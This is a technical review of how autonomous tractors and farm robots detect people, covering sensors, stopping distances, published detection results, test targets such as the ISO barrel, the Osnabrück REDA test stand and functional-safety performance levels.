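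A real machine can react faster than the tractor was assumed to. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026) analyses the stopping distance of the Grillon, a two-tonne weeding robot from the French company Cyclair. At its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.57 to 0.63 metres to stop, depending on which of two vision models it uses. With the slower model, it covers most of that distance, 0.41 metres, before the braking command reaches the wheels. The remaining 0.22 metres implies braking at about 3.3 metres per second squared, close to the figure assumed for the tractor.

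The faster model takes 14 milliseconds to process an image and the slower one takes 64. Using the faster model shortens the stopping distance by only 6 cm. The camera adds 100 milliseconds and data transmission another 70, so an engineer who wants to shorten the distance further would do better to start with those delays.

### Bumpers, ultrasonic sensors, lidar and radar

A machine that relies on a bumper has to stop within the distance the bumper can compress. At 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the same braking, it stops in about 9 cm. At 10 km/h it needs nearly 1.6 metres. A bumper is therefore a good main safeguard for a slow, light machine but only a backup on a tractor.

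An ultrasonic sensor sends out pulses of sound and measures how long the echo takes to return. It works in the dark, but usually only over a few metres. Soft clothing can absorb the sound, and a body at an angle can reflect it away from the receiver. Grass also produces echoes, and several sensors on one machine can interfere with each other.

Lidar does the same with laser light and measures distance much more precisely. *Ambient Awareness for Agricultural Robotic Vehicles* (Reina, Milella and colleagues, 2016) puts its useful range at up to 30 to 40 metres, though many newer units reach further. Dust, fog and rain scatter the light, and a cloud of dust can hide a person or look like a solid object.

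The simplest lidars scan in a single flat plane, which causes trouble on rough ground. If the sensor is 80 cm above the ground and the tractor pitches down by 3 degrees, the beam hits the soil about 15 metres ahead. If the tractor pitches up by 3 degrees, the beam is 1.6 metres high at that distance and passes over a child's head. Lidars that scan in many planes reduce this problem, but older ones could be slow. The rotating lidar that Reina and colleagues used took about 3 seconds to complete a scan. A tractor at 10 km/h travels more than 8 metres in that time.

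Radar uses radio waves, which pass through dust and fog. Reina and colleagues put its range at 100 to 150 metres, but its low resolution makes it hard to tell what it has detected. A person reflects radio waves far less strongly than a metal gate, so a child standing beside the gate may not show up as a separate object.

### Colour, stereo and thermal cameras

A colour camera records the most detail, and software can use it to distinguish a person from a post of the same height, but it needs good light. Low sun can wash out the image, deep shade can hide someone in dark clothes, and at night the camera can detect people only as far as the machine's lamps reach. Dust and fog reduce contrast and scatter lamplight back into the lens.

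A stereo camera measures distance by comparing the images from two lenses set a known distance apart. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. The error in the measurement grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a camera that is wrong by 10 cm at 5 metres may be wrong by 1.6 metres at 20 metres. Both lenses also need to be clean. A tractor working in dry soil raises dust that settles on its cameras, so the system has to check for dirt and slow or stop the tractor when the images are no longer reliable.

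Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work in complete darkness. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) states that people often stand out strongly against natural backgrounds, especially in shade and low light. The contrast is weaker on a hot afternoon, when bare soil or straw may be as warm as a person's clothing. ISO lists this low contrast as a cause of missed detection. Stones and metal heated by the sun can also look like warm bodies and cause false stops.

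### People hidden in the crop

Vegetation causes problems for all of these sensors, even in good weather. Christiansen (2017), in *TractorEYE*, explains why methods from self-driving cars don't transfer easily to fields. A car can treat anything that sticks up from the road as an obstacle, but in a field the crop sticks up too, and a person may be lower than the top of it. Christiansen, Sørensen and colleagues (2016) warned in *Towards Autonomous Plant Production using Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* that sensors which measure distance would hardly detect children or people lying down unless they rose above the crop.

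The Grillon's safety lidar is 80 cm above the ground, because a lower one would detect the plants and keep stopping the machine. Biardeau and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect anything shorter than that. A standing two-year-old would barely reach the beam, and an adult lying in the crop would be far below it. The engineers have in effect accepted some missed detections to avoid false stops.

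A thermal camera only partly solves the problem, because leaves block body heat as well as visible light. It can still detect a warm patch through a gap in the leaves, even when the patch is too small for a colour camera to recognise as part of a person. The forest study also tested combining images from many viewpoints in a simulated forest, so that a part of a person hidden by leaves in one image was visible in another. A moving tractor could do something similar, but only if enough gaps appear while it still has room to stop.

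### Detection results up to 2022

The most detailed figures on detecting people who are partly hidden or in different postures come from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed eleven people in an orange grove and an apple orchard from a tractor and a pickup truck. The people stood, crouched, walked and climbed ladders, and mannequins replaced them for falling and lying down. The researchers labelled 76,662 images containing people and tested four detectors on images not used for training.

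They scored each detector by its average detection rate. This is the percentage of labelled people it found, averaged over several false-alarm rates and several rules for how closely its box had to match the person's outline. These were the results for the best detector:

| Situation | Average detection rate |
|---|---:|
| More than 70% of the person visible | 67.3% |
| 30% to 70% visible | 47.2% |
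| Less than 30% visible | 16.8% |
| Usual postures | 62.7% |
| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 41.1% |
| Medium size in the image, mostly 10 to 20 metres away | 70.7% |
| Small in the image, mostly further away | 47.6% |

The score is stricter than safety requires, since a tractor can stop for a person even if the box around them is badly placed. The differences between the scores are more informative. A person who has collapsed in the weeds is among the hardest to detect and the least able to get out of the way. Scores were also lower for people who stayed still (56.4%) than for people who moved (70.4%).

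Two other detectors that led in tests on city streets scored only 14% and 19% on the unusual postures, even after training on the orchard images. The best detector scored 41.9% among orange trees after training on apple orchards alone, and 59.1% after training on both apple and orange orchards. Adding images from city streets did not help.

For open fields, the Danish dataset *FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017) provides about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing grass, made with lidar, radar, thermal cameras and several other cameras. The people, mannequins and other obstacles have known positions, so other researchers can test their detectors on the recordings. Christiansen developed a detector that looks for anything unusual in a field, and reported that it found people 45 to 90 metres away better than a leading general detector. That range would be enough for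 every case in the stopping-distance table, provided the person was visible.

A model can classify most of the pixels in an image correctly and still miss a person. Christiansen and colleagues tested a model trained on everyday photographs. It classified only 71% of the pixels correctly in five images of row crops, but 95% in five images of grass mowing. In one of the mowing images, it classified a distant person as part of the field. The person took up so few pixels that the error hardly affected the model's accuracy.

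*A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection* (Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues, 2022) measures how much training on field images improves human detection. The field images came from cameras on the Robotti, a Danish field robot. A detector trained on a large collection of everyday photographs found 55% of the people. After further training on a mix of those photographs and field images, it found 70%.

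### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vision models have improved greatly since the orchard study, so a detector trained on the same images could probably score higher now. But there are few recent results on detecting people in crops, and most don't show how often a machine would miss someone.

In *Enhanced obstacle detection for intelligent agricultural machinery via transfer learning* (August 2026), Wan, Guan and colleagues report one of the highest scores. They trained a detector first on 70,552 general images of people, vehicles and cows, then on farmland images from eastern China. It scored 0.934 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed objects and false alarms across seven types of object. It processed 82.6 images a second on a small computer suitable for a tractor, fast enough that it would add little to the stopping distance.

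The detector would probably score lower on new farms. The researchers had only 406 original images, which they expanded to 1,624 by adding blur, noise and changes in brightness before splitting them into training and test sets. If the split was random, about 97% of the test images had another version of the same photograph in the training set. A fairer test would use fields and people that do not appear in the training images.

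Biardeau and colleagues designed a model to detect obstacles that nobody thought to include in the training data. It learns what a field without obstacles looks like and gives a high score to anything that differs. They trained it on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields. In other rapeseed images, it scored an image with an obstacle higher than one without 97.3% of the time. The figure was 88.0% in maize, which it had not been trained on.

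Anomaly detection suits open environments because nobody has to list the possible obstacles in advance. However, the training data has to cover the normal conditions. Small shadows in the maize were flagged as abnormal by a model whose rapeseed training data lacked them, and this could cause false stops. The test obstacles were mostly objects such as tarpaulins, hoses and fence posts, with only occasional people, so the results don't show how well the method detects a child.

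Large pretrained models seem to help detectors cope with a change of crop. All the newer methods in that comparison used image features from a network trained on a large general collection of images. Two of them, which compare those features more directly, scored about 0.92 in maize, while older methods that learned only from field images scored 0.54 to 0.64. The comparison also used SAM 2, a large general model for outlining objects, but only to help label the test images. Models like SAM 2 may well detect people in crops better than these specialised ones, though a model too slow for the tractor's computer would make the tractor take longer to stop.

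The most relevant recent work on detecting people at night or in unusual postures comes from search and rescue. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) combines lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera, and includes recordings of people in varied postures by day and night. Its method was the most accurate of those compared and took about half as long as other methods that combine sensors. These results don't show how it would perform on a vibrating tractor in a dusty field, but the combination of sensors is the right one to try.

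Manufacturers already sell machines that depend on automatic person detection. In January 2025, John Deere presented a kit that puts 16 cameras around a large tillage tractor, and an orchard version that adds lidar. Manufacturers do not seem to publish how often their machines miss a person within the stopping distance. A buyer would learn much more from that rate than from the number of cameras.

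### Images and encounters

Most of these studies score individual images, but a bystander's safety depends on whether the machine stops in time during the encounter. A tractor approaching a person at 10 km/h takes about 5.7 seconds to go from 20 metres away to the last point at which it can stop without hitting them. A camera that takes 7.5 images a second, like the one in the orchard study, records about 43 images in that time, and the tractor needs to detect the person in only a few of them.

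Suppose two detectors get the same score on the usual per-image measure because each finds 90% of the people in a set of images. The first misses everyone in one image out of ten, at random, so the machine will almost certainly detect them in other images and stop for all of them. The second misses the same person out of ten in every image, perhaps because that person is lying down, so the machine will run over one person in ten.

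A real detector's misses are partly correlated. A person hidden in one image is likely to be hidden in the next, so multiplying the miss rates of successive images gives far too low an estimate of the risk of missing them. For the same reason, 76,662 images of eleven people are much weaker evidence than 76,662 encounters with different people would be.

ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), a British test procedure for farm robots, comes closer to measuring encounters. Its detection rate is the share of trials in which an observer records that the robot detected a person or dummy. Trials vary the target's distance, angle, clothing and concealment. But the robot stands still, the ground is firm and dry, and the standing dummies are 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall. The light is between 100 and 1,000 lux, while direct sunlight can reach 100,000, so the test leaves out glare and darkness.

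A detection also has to come early enough. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) estimates the chance that a robot treating strawberries with ultraviolet light remains unaware of a person until it is too late to act. This is a better measure than a per-image score because it counts a late detection as a failure. An earlier analysis had found that the risk was greatest when someone approached from the side while the robot was changing rows.

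Software that tracks people between images can help with both problems. If a person disappears behind a tree for a second, the machine can treat them as still there. LCAS's *Agri-Human Dataset Benchmark*, from the University of Lincoln, compares detectors and tracking methods for this kind of work. It also tests how well a detector trained in one farm setting works in another, which should expose some problems that a random split of similar images hides.

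### False stops

Every detector reports a person only when its confidence score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer people but causes more false stops. Pezzementi and colleagues tested detectors at false-alarm rates between one in ten images and one in a thousand. At 7.5 images a second, even the lowest rate would produce more than 200 false alarms in an eight-hour day.

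The usual remedy for false alarms is to stop only when the system detects a person in several images in a row. Requiring three in a row at 7.5 images a second delays the reaction by about 0.27 seconds, or 0.7 metres at 10 km/h. This requirement filters out brief errors caused by noise, but a bush that looks like a crouching person will probably look like one in every image.

Suppose a tractor makes 20 false stops a day because of waving grass, and each takes someone five minutes to check. The farm loses an hour and 40 minutes a day. If a person is in the way once in 20 working days, there are 400 false stops for each real one. After a few weeks, most people would restart the tractor without looking carefully, and many would want to lower its sensitivity.

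ISO's rule against settings outside the permitted range applies here too, but an owner can still choose the least sensitive setting allowed or tilt the sensor upwards. A system that rarely stops without reason is better protection, because an owner who trusts it has no motive to tamper with it.

For any given detector, setting the threshold means trading false detections against missed people, but better training can reduce both. In experiments by Nousi and colleagues, 30% of the original detector's detections were false when the test included empty fields. Further training on images of empty fields reduced this to 21%, and the detector did not miss more people. Training on field images with and without people, together with the general photographs, reduced it to 6%, and the detector found more of the people.

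The machine can also slow down when a detection is uncertain. Slowing from 10 to 5 km/h cuts a tractor's stopping distance from 4.1 to 1.7 metres and gives it more time to collect images. If the shape turns out to be grass, the tractor has lost a few seconds and nobody has had to walk across the field.

*Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023) presents safety rules for a robotic grass mower and tests them in simulation. Under these rules, the mower can't return directly to normal work when its detector loses sight of a person in the danger zone, and it must stop or request help if the detector sends no result for too long. Both rules are sensible, but they make each false detection more disruptive, which is another reason to reduce false detections.

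### Combining several sensors

Different sensors have different weaknesses, so combining them should reduce missed detections. Radar can keep working in dust that blocks a camera's view, and a thermal camera can detect a person at night whom a colour camera would miss. Bell proposed several layers of different sensors for the orchard robot because two identical sensors are likely to fail at the same time.

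If two sensors each miss 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. But if half of each sensor's misses are the same people, hidden behind thick foliage, the pair will miss those 5% of people plus a few others, or about 5.3% in total. A third sensor that also can't detect people through foliage would hardly improve this.

The result also depends on how the machine combines the sensors. If either sensor can stop the machine, the false stops of both add up. If both must report a person before it stops, false stops become rarer, but in the example with unrelated failures the system misses 19% of people, nearly twice as many as either sensor alone. A reasonable compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports a person and stop when the second does too or the object gets close.

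Engineers should choose sensors by the conditions in which they fail, and test the combination in the worst of those conditions. A colour camera and a lidar work well together in low sun but poorly in dust. Adding radar helps with dust, but engineers cannot rely on any of the three to find a small child sitting deep in a wet crop. If children can get into the field, the tractor has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a child becomes visible, or someone has to make sure that no child is there.

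## Test targets and what passing a test shows

Testers can't put children in front of a moving tractor to see whether it stops, so they use a test target, such as a dummy, a cylinder or a barrel. A pass is good evidence only if the machine would react to a person as it does to the target. A machine with a bumper usually would, but one that relies on a camera with trained software may react to the two very differently.

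### The barrel experiment

The draft of the first edition of ISO 18497 specified a barrel-shaped obstacle meant to resemble the head and torso of a seated person. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016), in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines*, showed that a camera system could learn to detect this barrel without learning to detect people.

The researchers, from Aarhus University in Denmark, shot five short iPhone videos of the barrel and extracted 437 images from them. They used samples from these images, and a larger number of samples without a barrel, to retrain AlexNet, a neural network already trained to classify everyday photographs. The retraining took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. The detector searched each camera image at 13 different scales so it could find the barrel far away or close up.

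They then tested the detector on recordings from a machine driving towards and past stationary obstacles, including barrels, people and animals. In row crops, it found a barrel on all 14 approaches, at an average distance of 14.6 metres. In grass mowing, where the grass hid much of the barrel, it found the barrel on all eight approaches, but only from about 6 metres. That would be just enough distance for the tractor in the earlier stopping-distance table to stop from 10 km/h on level wet grass, and far too little from 20 km/h. The detector did not find any of the people.

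The study's main figures are for precision, the share of detections that were correct. In row crops, 2,851 of 2,852 detections were barrels, a precision of 99.9%. In grass, precision was 90.8%, and most false detections were of the tractor itself, which was always in the picture.

Precision is a poor measure of safety because it ignores everything the detector misses. In this experiment, detecting a person would even have lowered the score, because only barrels counted as correct. The row-crop recordings contained 12,288 labels for people, animals and other obstacles that were not barrels. The detector made only one false detection there, so it responded to at most one of them.

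The draft standard required a success rate of 99.99% but was unclear about how to measure it. The detector succeeded in all 22 approaches, but across individual images it found only 36.7% of the labelled barrels in row crops and 28.1% in grass, largely because many of them were still too far away. The same detector could therefore have a perfect record or fall far short of the target, depending on whether success is counted by approach or by image.

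The experiment doesn't quite prove that such a system would have complied. Twenty-two approaches are far too few to show a 99.99% success rate, and the researchers had no recordings in bad weather. But more videos of barrels would probably have improved the results, and the detector would still have missed the people.

### Matching the target to the sensor

A bumper would avoid this problem because it responds only to force. If it trips when it hits a barrel, it will also trip when it hits a shin that pushes back equally hard.

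A lidar that can detect a barrel 8 metres away can also detect a seated person of the same size whose clothes reflect as much light. Steen and colleagues accept that the barrel is a sensible test target for lidar and ultrasonic sensors, but their own detector had learned the barrel's particular shape, texture and colour, which no person shares.

A test target can stand in for a bystander only if it matches the property that the sensor responds to. A target for a bumper has to resist contact as a body would, and a target for a thermal camera has to be as warm as a body. For a learned camera system, this property is hard to identify, because the network may have learned to use any feature that distinguished one set of training images from another.

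ISO's standard for parking aids in cars defines its test objects for ultrasonic sensors, which were the most common type at the time (ISO, 2023). If a parking aid uses another technology, the standard requires a check of whether the objects suit it.

Even a lidar needs to be tested on more than one target, because one tested only on a white barrel might not detect someone in dark trousers. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the international standard for safety laser scanners, which requires test pieces with three kinds of surface. The black surface reflects 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. The white one reflects 80% to 90%, and the third is retroreflective, like a safety vest, and sends the light straight back to the sensor.

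A lidar can have the same weakness as the barrel detector if trained software decides which groups of points are people. The lidar would still detect a crouching child, but the software might classify the child as a bush.

### Cylinders, barrels and model children

The targets in current use differ greatly. The robotic mower standard uses an upright cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high. SIST's edition of amendment A3 requires the cylinder to be rigid and non-metallic, and to match the background in colour or shade and its surroundings in temperature.

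The mower cylinder is a demanding target in some ways because it has no colour contrast, body heat or strong radar echo from metal. A warm child in a red jumper should be easier to detect. A thermal camera that reliably detected the farm barrel, kept warm by hot water, would probably miss the cylinder.

The cylinder still poorly represents a hand lying flat on the grass. That will matter more if draft A4 takes effect, because non-contact sensors could then replace the bumper instead of only supplementing it.

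Memmesheimer and colleagues needed test targets for a robot that collects cigarette ends and bottle caps in public parks. They found that existing targets imitated things like adult legs, but not children, walking aids or objects that are hard for sensors to detect, so they made their own. The table compares some of their targets with targets from standards.

| Target | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
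| Mower standard | Upright cylinder, 40 cm high and 7 cm across | Non-metallic, same shade and temperature as its surroundings |
| Draft ISO 18497 | Barrel resembling a seated person's head and torso | Set colour and material, warmed with hot water |
| Standard for driverless industrial trucks | Two cylinders, for a standing and a lying person | Reflects 2% to 6% of light |
| Park robot, standing five-year-old | Cylinder on a tapering base, 100 cm high and up to 12 cm across | Dull cloth or denim |
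| Park robot, squatting five-year-old | Cylinder, 50 cm high and 30 cm across | Dull cloth or denim |

The targets also included a pipe 2 cm thick, which represented a hiking pole, and a thin chrome pipe, which represented the leg of a charcoal grill. A robot that knocks away a hiking pole could make someone fall, and one that knocks over a grill could scatter hot embers over people nearby. The robot's camera detected the targets in most cases but missed the grill leg.

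The robot's certified safety functions relied on a bumper and did not include the camera. The grill leg was still a useful test because it revealed a failure that a person-shaped cylinder would not have.

Better models of children exist, mainly for testing cars. ISO (2025) specifies two stationary dummies, one of an infant aged 9 to 12 months and one of a two-year-old, and how they should appear to cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. It does not set a test procedure or a pass mark, so a tractor maker could use the dummies but would have to decide where to put them and how often the tractor must stop to pass.

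### ISO 18497-4

Part 4 of the 2024 edition of ISO 18497 deals with testing. It covers methods of verification (checking that a machine meets its requirements) and principles of validation (checking that it is suitable for its intended use). According to the foreword, ISO (2024) substantially revised the material to allow for the wide range of farm machines and their uses.

The clause on these methods and principles takes up only about four pages. Four annexes fill the next thirty or so:

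- Annex A covers the physical properties of people and objects.
- Annex B covers environmental influences.
- Annex C covers test objects.
- Annex D gives examples of test procedures.

All four annexes are informative, so unless a type C standard sets the dummies, weather and procedures, the manufacturer chooses them.

This partly answers the objection to the barrel. A maker of camera systems can no longer assume that the test will use one barrel, and a maker of radar systems can choose a target that suits radar. But two tractors could pass tests based on Part 4 with different dummies in different weather, so a buyer should ask for the test report. A manufacturer could also choose an easy target unintentionally, for instance by testing with the mannequin its engineers used to train the software.

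### The Osnabrück test stand

The most thorough published method for testing person detection on farm machines is REDA ("real environment detection area"). Researchers at the University of Applied Sciences in Osnabrück, Germany, developed it with B. Strautmann & Söhne, a company that was building an autonomous feed mixer and could not find a suitable sensor on the market.

*Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) describes the test stand, which sits on a concrete base of 10 by 6 metres between a silo and a cultivated field. One motorised frame moves the sensors at up to 2 metres per second, the top speed of the feed mixer, and another moves a dummy at up to 2.3 metres per second.

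The dummy represents a child of six or seven and comes from tests of emergency braking in cars. Its normal clothes reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, the kind that many lidars use. Because this makes the dummy fairly easy to detect, the researchers dressed it in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. Its radar echo was weaker than a grown man's, as it should be for a child, and the new clothes did not change it significantly.

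Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems: four lidars, three radars, six ultrasonic sensors, a stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance from the travel time of light. The researchers divided them into three groups and tested one group at a time so that similar sensors would not interfere with each other. Each test then works as follows:

1. The manufacturer sets the area in front of the sensor in which the system should detect a person.
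2. The stand moves the dummy in and out of this area from several directions. In some scenarios the sensors move too.
3. Every 6 milliseconds, a computer records the positions of the dummy and the sensors, and whether the system reports an object. At the highest combined speed, the dummy and the sensors move only 2.6 cm relative to each other between readings.
4. Software draws an outline around the positions where the system detected the dummy and removes any gaps. The result is the real detection area.
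5. The researchers compare this with the area that the manufacturer set. A reading inside the set area without a detection is a miss, and a detection outside it is a false alarm.

The stand runs this test every three hours, day and night, and whenever it is raining or foggy. A weather station and a visibility meter record the conditions. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 6,000 measurements for each system from 250 days. A climate chamber can produce fog or rain on demand, but it can't easily reproduce the combinations that occur on a farm, such as dew with low sun or silage dust with wind.

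### Results from the stand

The published results mostly cover a single lidar that scans in one plane. Its actual detection area matched the configured area much better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320 milliseconds. The dummy can move 74 cm in 320 milliseconds and 18 cm in 80, so at the slower setting the lidar reports the dummy when it is already well inside the area.

In fog with visibility below 200 metres, the lidar's detection area grew well beyond the set area because the lidar responded to the fog as well as to the dummy. This would cause a farmer unnecessary stops. Meltebrink and colleagues also overlaid the results for five weather conditions to find the area that the lidar covered in all of them. Fog limited this common area the most.

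In another example, a radar and a stereo camera each had a real detection area of 20 square metres. The camera's area was one compact shape, while the radar's was in several pieces with gaps between them. A person could walk through a gap undetected, so a manufacturer that published only the size of the area would hide the problem.

This kind of detail is very useful to an engineer choosing a sensor. A published comparison of all 15 systems would be even more useful, since a good result for one lidar in fog doesn't help the engineer decide between radar and a camera.

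The method shares some of the barrel's limitations. The thousands of measurements show how a system detects one upright dummy in black cotton. They don't show whether it would detect a child lying down or one hidden by maize, and a learned system could recognise this dummy better than it recognises real children. The area around the stand is fenced and kept clear so that the dummy is the only object to detect. This keeps the measurements clean but excludes the waving grass that causes many false stops.

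### Scores for reliability and availability

Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues (2024), in *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems*, turned these measurements into three percentages:

- **Reliability** is the share of readings inside the detection area in which the system reports the dummy.
- **Availability** is the share of readings outside the area in which it correctly reports nothing.
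- **Usability** is the share of all readings that are correct.

Before calculating the scores, the researchers shift the edge of the area to allow for the sensor's known delay, and ignore readings close to the edge, where a swinging arm could affect the result. These adjustments make the test fairer, but allowing for the delay means that a slow system can score as well as a fast one. The researchers calculate that a machine moving at 25 km/h travels 6.94 metres during a one-second delay.

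The worked example uses invented values of 84.44% for reliability, 90.96% for availability and 88.67% for usability. They show a weakness in the usability score. The three values are consistent only if about 35% of the readings are inside the area and 65% outside. A broken sensor that never reported anything would therefore have a usability of 65%, so a designer who cares about bystanders should look at reliability first.

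Like the per-image scores discussed earlier, reliability doesn't show whether the misses are spread over everyone or concentrated on a few people. A system with 90% reliability might detect every person slightly late or miss one person in ten completely, so manufacturers should report missed crossings as well as missed readings.

No standard yet specifies the score a machine needs. Komesker and colleagues suggest that a future rule might, for example, require a reliability above 90% for performance level c. That would allow about one complete miss in every ten crossings, which is far too lenient for a machine that can crush someone. Most of the team worked for SICK, a sensor manufacturer that supplied data for the study. They know sensors well, but safety authorities and farmworkers should also have a say in where to set the limit.

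### Procedures from Lincoln and the VDMA

ARRNet, the British network whose live detection test was mentioned earlier, has a sequence of three tests for small and medium-sized farm robots. The robot must pass a test on recorded data before it takes the live detection test, which uses real adults as well as dummies. The robot moves only in the third test, described in ARRNet's *Safety* (2025).

In this test the robot drives along a path 10 to 20 metres long at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. It meets an adult-sized dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box, which may be stationary or moving sideways. To pass, the robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within half a second, stay at least 30 cm away and not hit anything.

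ARRNet's mix of obstacles is a strength, because a robot that detects only adults could hit a trolley. The pass mark is less convincing, because ARRNet accepts as few as five repeats of each trial. A robot that misses one obstacle in five on average would still get through five trials without a miss about 33% of the time. A moving obstacle also enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives, which gives the robot plenty of time to react. A child can run out from behind a row of strawberries only one second before the robot arrives.

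The test also has no child-sized dummy, and its range of ground and light conditions is as limited as in the live detection test. It is a reasonable first check for a slow robot in a polytunnel with trained staff, but passing it would not show that the robot is safe at a farm where families pick their own fruit.

The VDMA, Germany's association of machinery manufacturers, also has a guideline on testing human detection. A common German procedure would make machines easier to compare, especially if it covered people crouching and lying down and required manufacturers to report every miss.

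### Training to the test

Manufacturers may be tempted to train their software for a published target. Steen and colleagues trained for one using only five phone videos and a couple of hours of computing. They did it to expose a weakness, and their study doesn't show that any manufacturer has done the same. But it could easily happen without dishonesty, because an engineer whose machine fails a test will naturally collect more images of the target and train the software until the machine passes. The proposed hedgehog dummy for mowers would create the same temptation.

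Adding images of a barrel to a large collection of images of people is acceptable, but it could raise the machine's score on the barrel without improving its ability to detect people. The official test would not reveal this because it uses only the barrel.

The simplest remedy is to vary the targets. Steen and colleagues recommend model animals and lifelike mannequins in standing, sitting and lying positions, but they warn that even this can't guarantee detection of real obstacles. A guide from the US standards body ASTM, listed by DIN Media, goes further with a set of everyday objects, including a ladder, chair, table and pallet. It requires testers to record details such as the model and a photograph so that others can repeat the test with the same object. An outdoor version could include a pushchair, a sleeping dog and a child's bicycle lying in the grass.

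Varying the targets works better if the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which ones its machine will face. Many public competitions for vision software do something similar by publishing training data but ranking entries against private reference labels, as *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) explains. A laboratory testing tractors could combine 12 dummies, 5 postures, 6 sets of clothes and 4 degrees of concealment into 1,440 different targets, and draw 60 at random for each test. Training the software to recognise people in general would then be easier than preparing for each combination.

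Manufacturers could fairly object that they need to know what a test requires before they spend money on it, and that they can't fix a failure if the laboratory won't describe it. The laboratory could meet both objections by publishing the full list of dummies, postures and clothes in advance, keeping secret only which ones it will draw, and giving the manufacturer the recordings afterwards. It would then have to add new dummies from time to time. This costs more than buying one barrel, but little compared with developing a driverless tractor.

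Testing with live people removes the doubt about whether a dummy looks human to the software. Keeping the robot still, as in ARRNet, is safe but leaves out the vibration and changing viewpoint of a moving machine. It is better to have a human driver film people from a moving tractor and run the detector on the recordings later, as Pezzementi and colleagues did in their orchards. Children could take part too, if they played behind a fence while the tractor drove past at a safe distance. The recordings would show whether the software detects them, but not whether the brakes would then stop the machine in time, which can be tested separately with a dummy.

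Simulation can cover cases that are too dangerous or rare to stage. Elster (2024), in a dissertation on radar sensors for automated vehicles, explains that real test drives can no longer demonstrate safety at an acceptable cost, so developers use simulations, which must also be validated. ISO's Part 4 also allows for simulation, since its annexes provide information for developing both simulations and physical tests.

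A simulated child is another stand-in, and it is valid only if the simulation reproduces what the sensor responds to. The distance from a lidar to a solid body is fairly easy to model, but it is much harder to model how wet leaves scatter radar waves, or how a bare foot among them looks to a particular neural network. Developers should therefore stage some of the simulated scenes with real dummies and real leaves, and check that the detector misses the same targets in both. If it finds the foot in the simulation but not in the garden, running more simulations of the same kind won't make the mower safer.

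## Component faults and perception that fails without a fault

An autonomous tractor may run over a child because a relay in its braking circuit has stuck, or because its software mistook the child for grass even though every part worked. Engineers have decades of experience with stuck relays and can quantify how well they have guarded against them, but they have no comparable method for this kind of perception error, which is probably the larger danger in a tall crop.

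### Performance levels

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping risk from faults in control systems acceptably low. According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), the discipline at first dealt with random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. As software took over more safety functions, attention shifted to systematic failures, which come from a mistake in design or manufacture and disappear only when someone corrects that mistake.

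Under ISO 13849, the general machinery standard for control systems, the designer first defines a safety function, such as stopping the wheels when a person comes within 5 metres. The designer then grades the risk by severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, and the grade determines the required performance level. The designer must show that the hardware and software reach that level.

The levels correspond to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI (2023) defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate, so a fault that only stops the tractor unnecessarily doesn't count. IDEC, a maker of safety components, puts level a at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per hour of operation. The table shows all five levels and what each would mean for 1,000 tractors that each work 1,000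 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures among 1,000 tractors |
|---|---:|---:|
| a | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 a year |
| b | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 a year |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 a year |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | One every 1 to 10 years |
| e | Less than 0.1 | Less than one every 10 years |

If a stopping circuit fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous operation, on average, that is once in 262,800 hours, or 3.8 times per million hours, which puts it in level b. It would have to be 38 times more reliable to reach level e, and better parts alone are unlikely to get it there.

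Designers therefore add a second channel, so that either one can stop the machine, and make the two check each other. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps because water gets into a shared connector, the pair fails about 0.08 times per million hours and reaches level e. If the share is 5%, the rate is 0.19 and the pair only reaches level d. (This rough calculation ignores separate failures that happen to coincide.)

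### The orchard robot and the farm standard

Bell's 1.9-tonne kiwifruit robot needed level e for commercial use. The same method would require only the less demanding level d if people were rarely near the robot, so Bell recommended seriously considering ways to limit how often they are. Bell also suggested that the robot log every person it detects, so that its developers could check whether they had guessed this exposure correctly. The log would omit anyone the robot missed, but it could still show that an orchard was much busier than the developers had assumed.

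Bell favoured a design with two channels that monitor each other, and found that earlier driverless tractors did not achieve this. One had a lidar, a bumper and a stereo camera, but they did not form separate channels, and the tractor had blind spots at its sides and rear. Another combined lidar with cameras, but every channel needed the lidar, so a single lidar fault could disable the whole system. Bell proposed adding a camera-only channel with its own processor.

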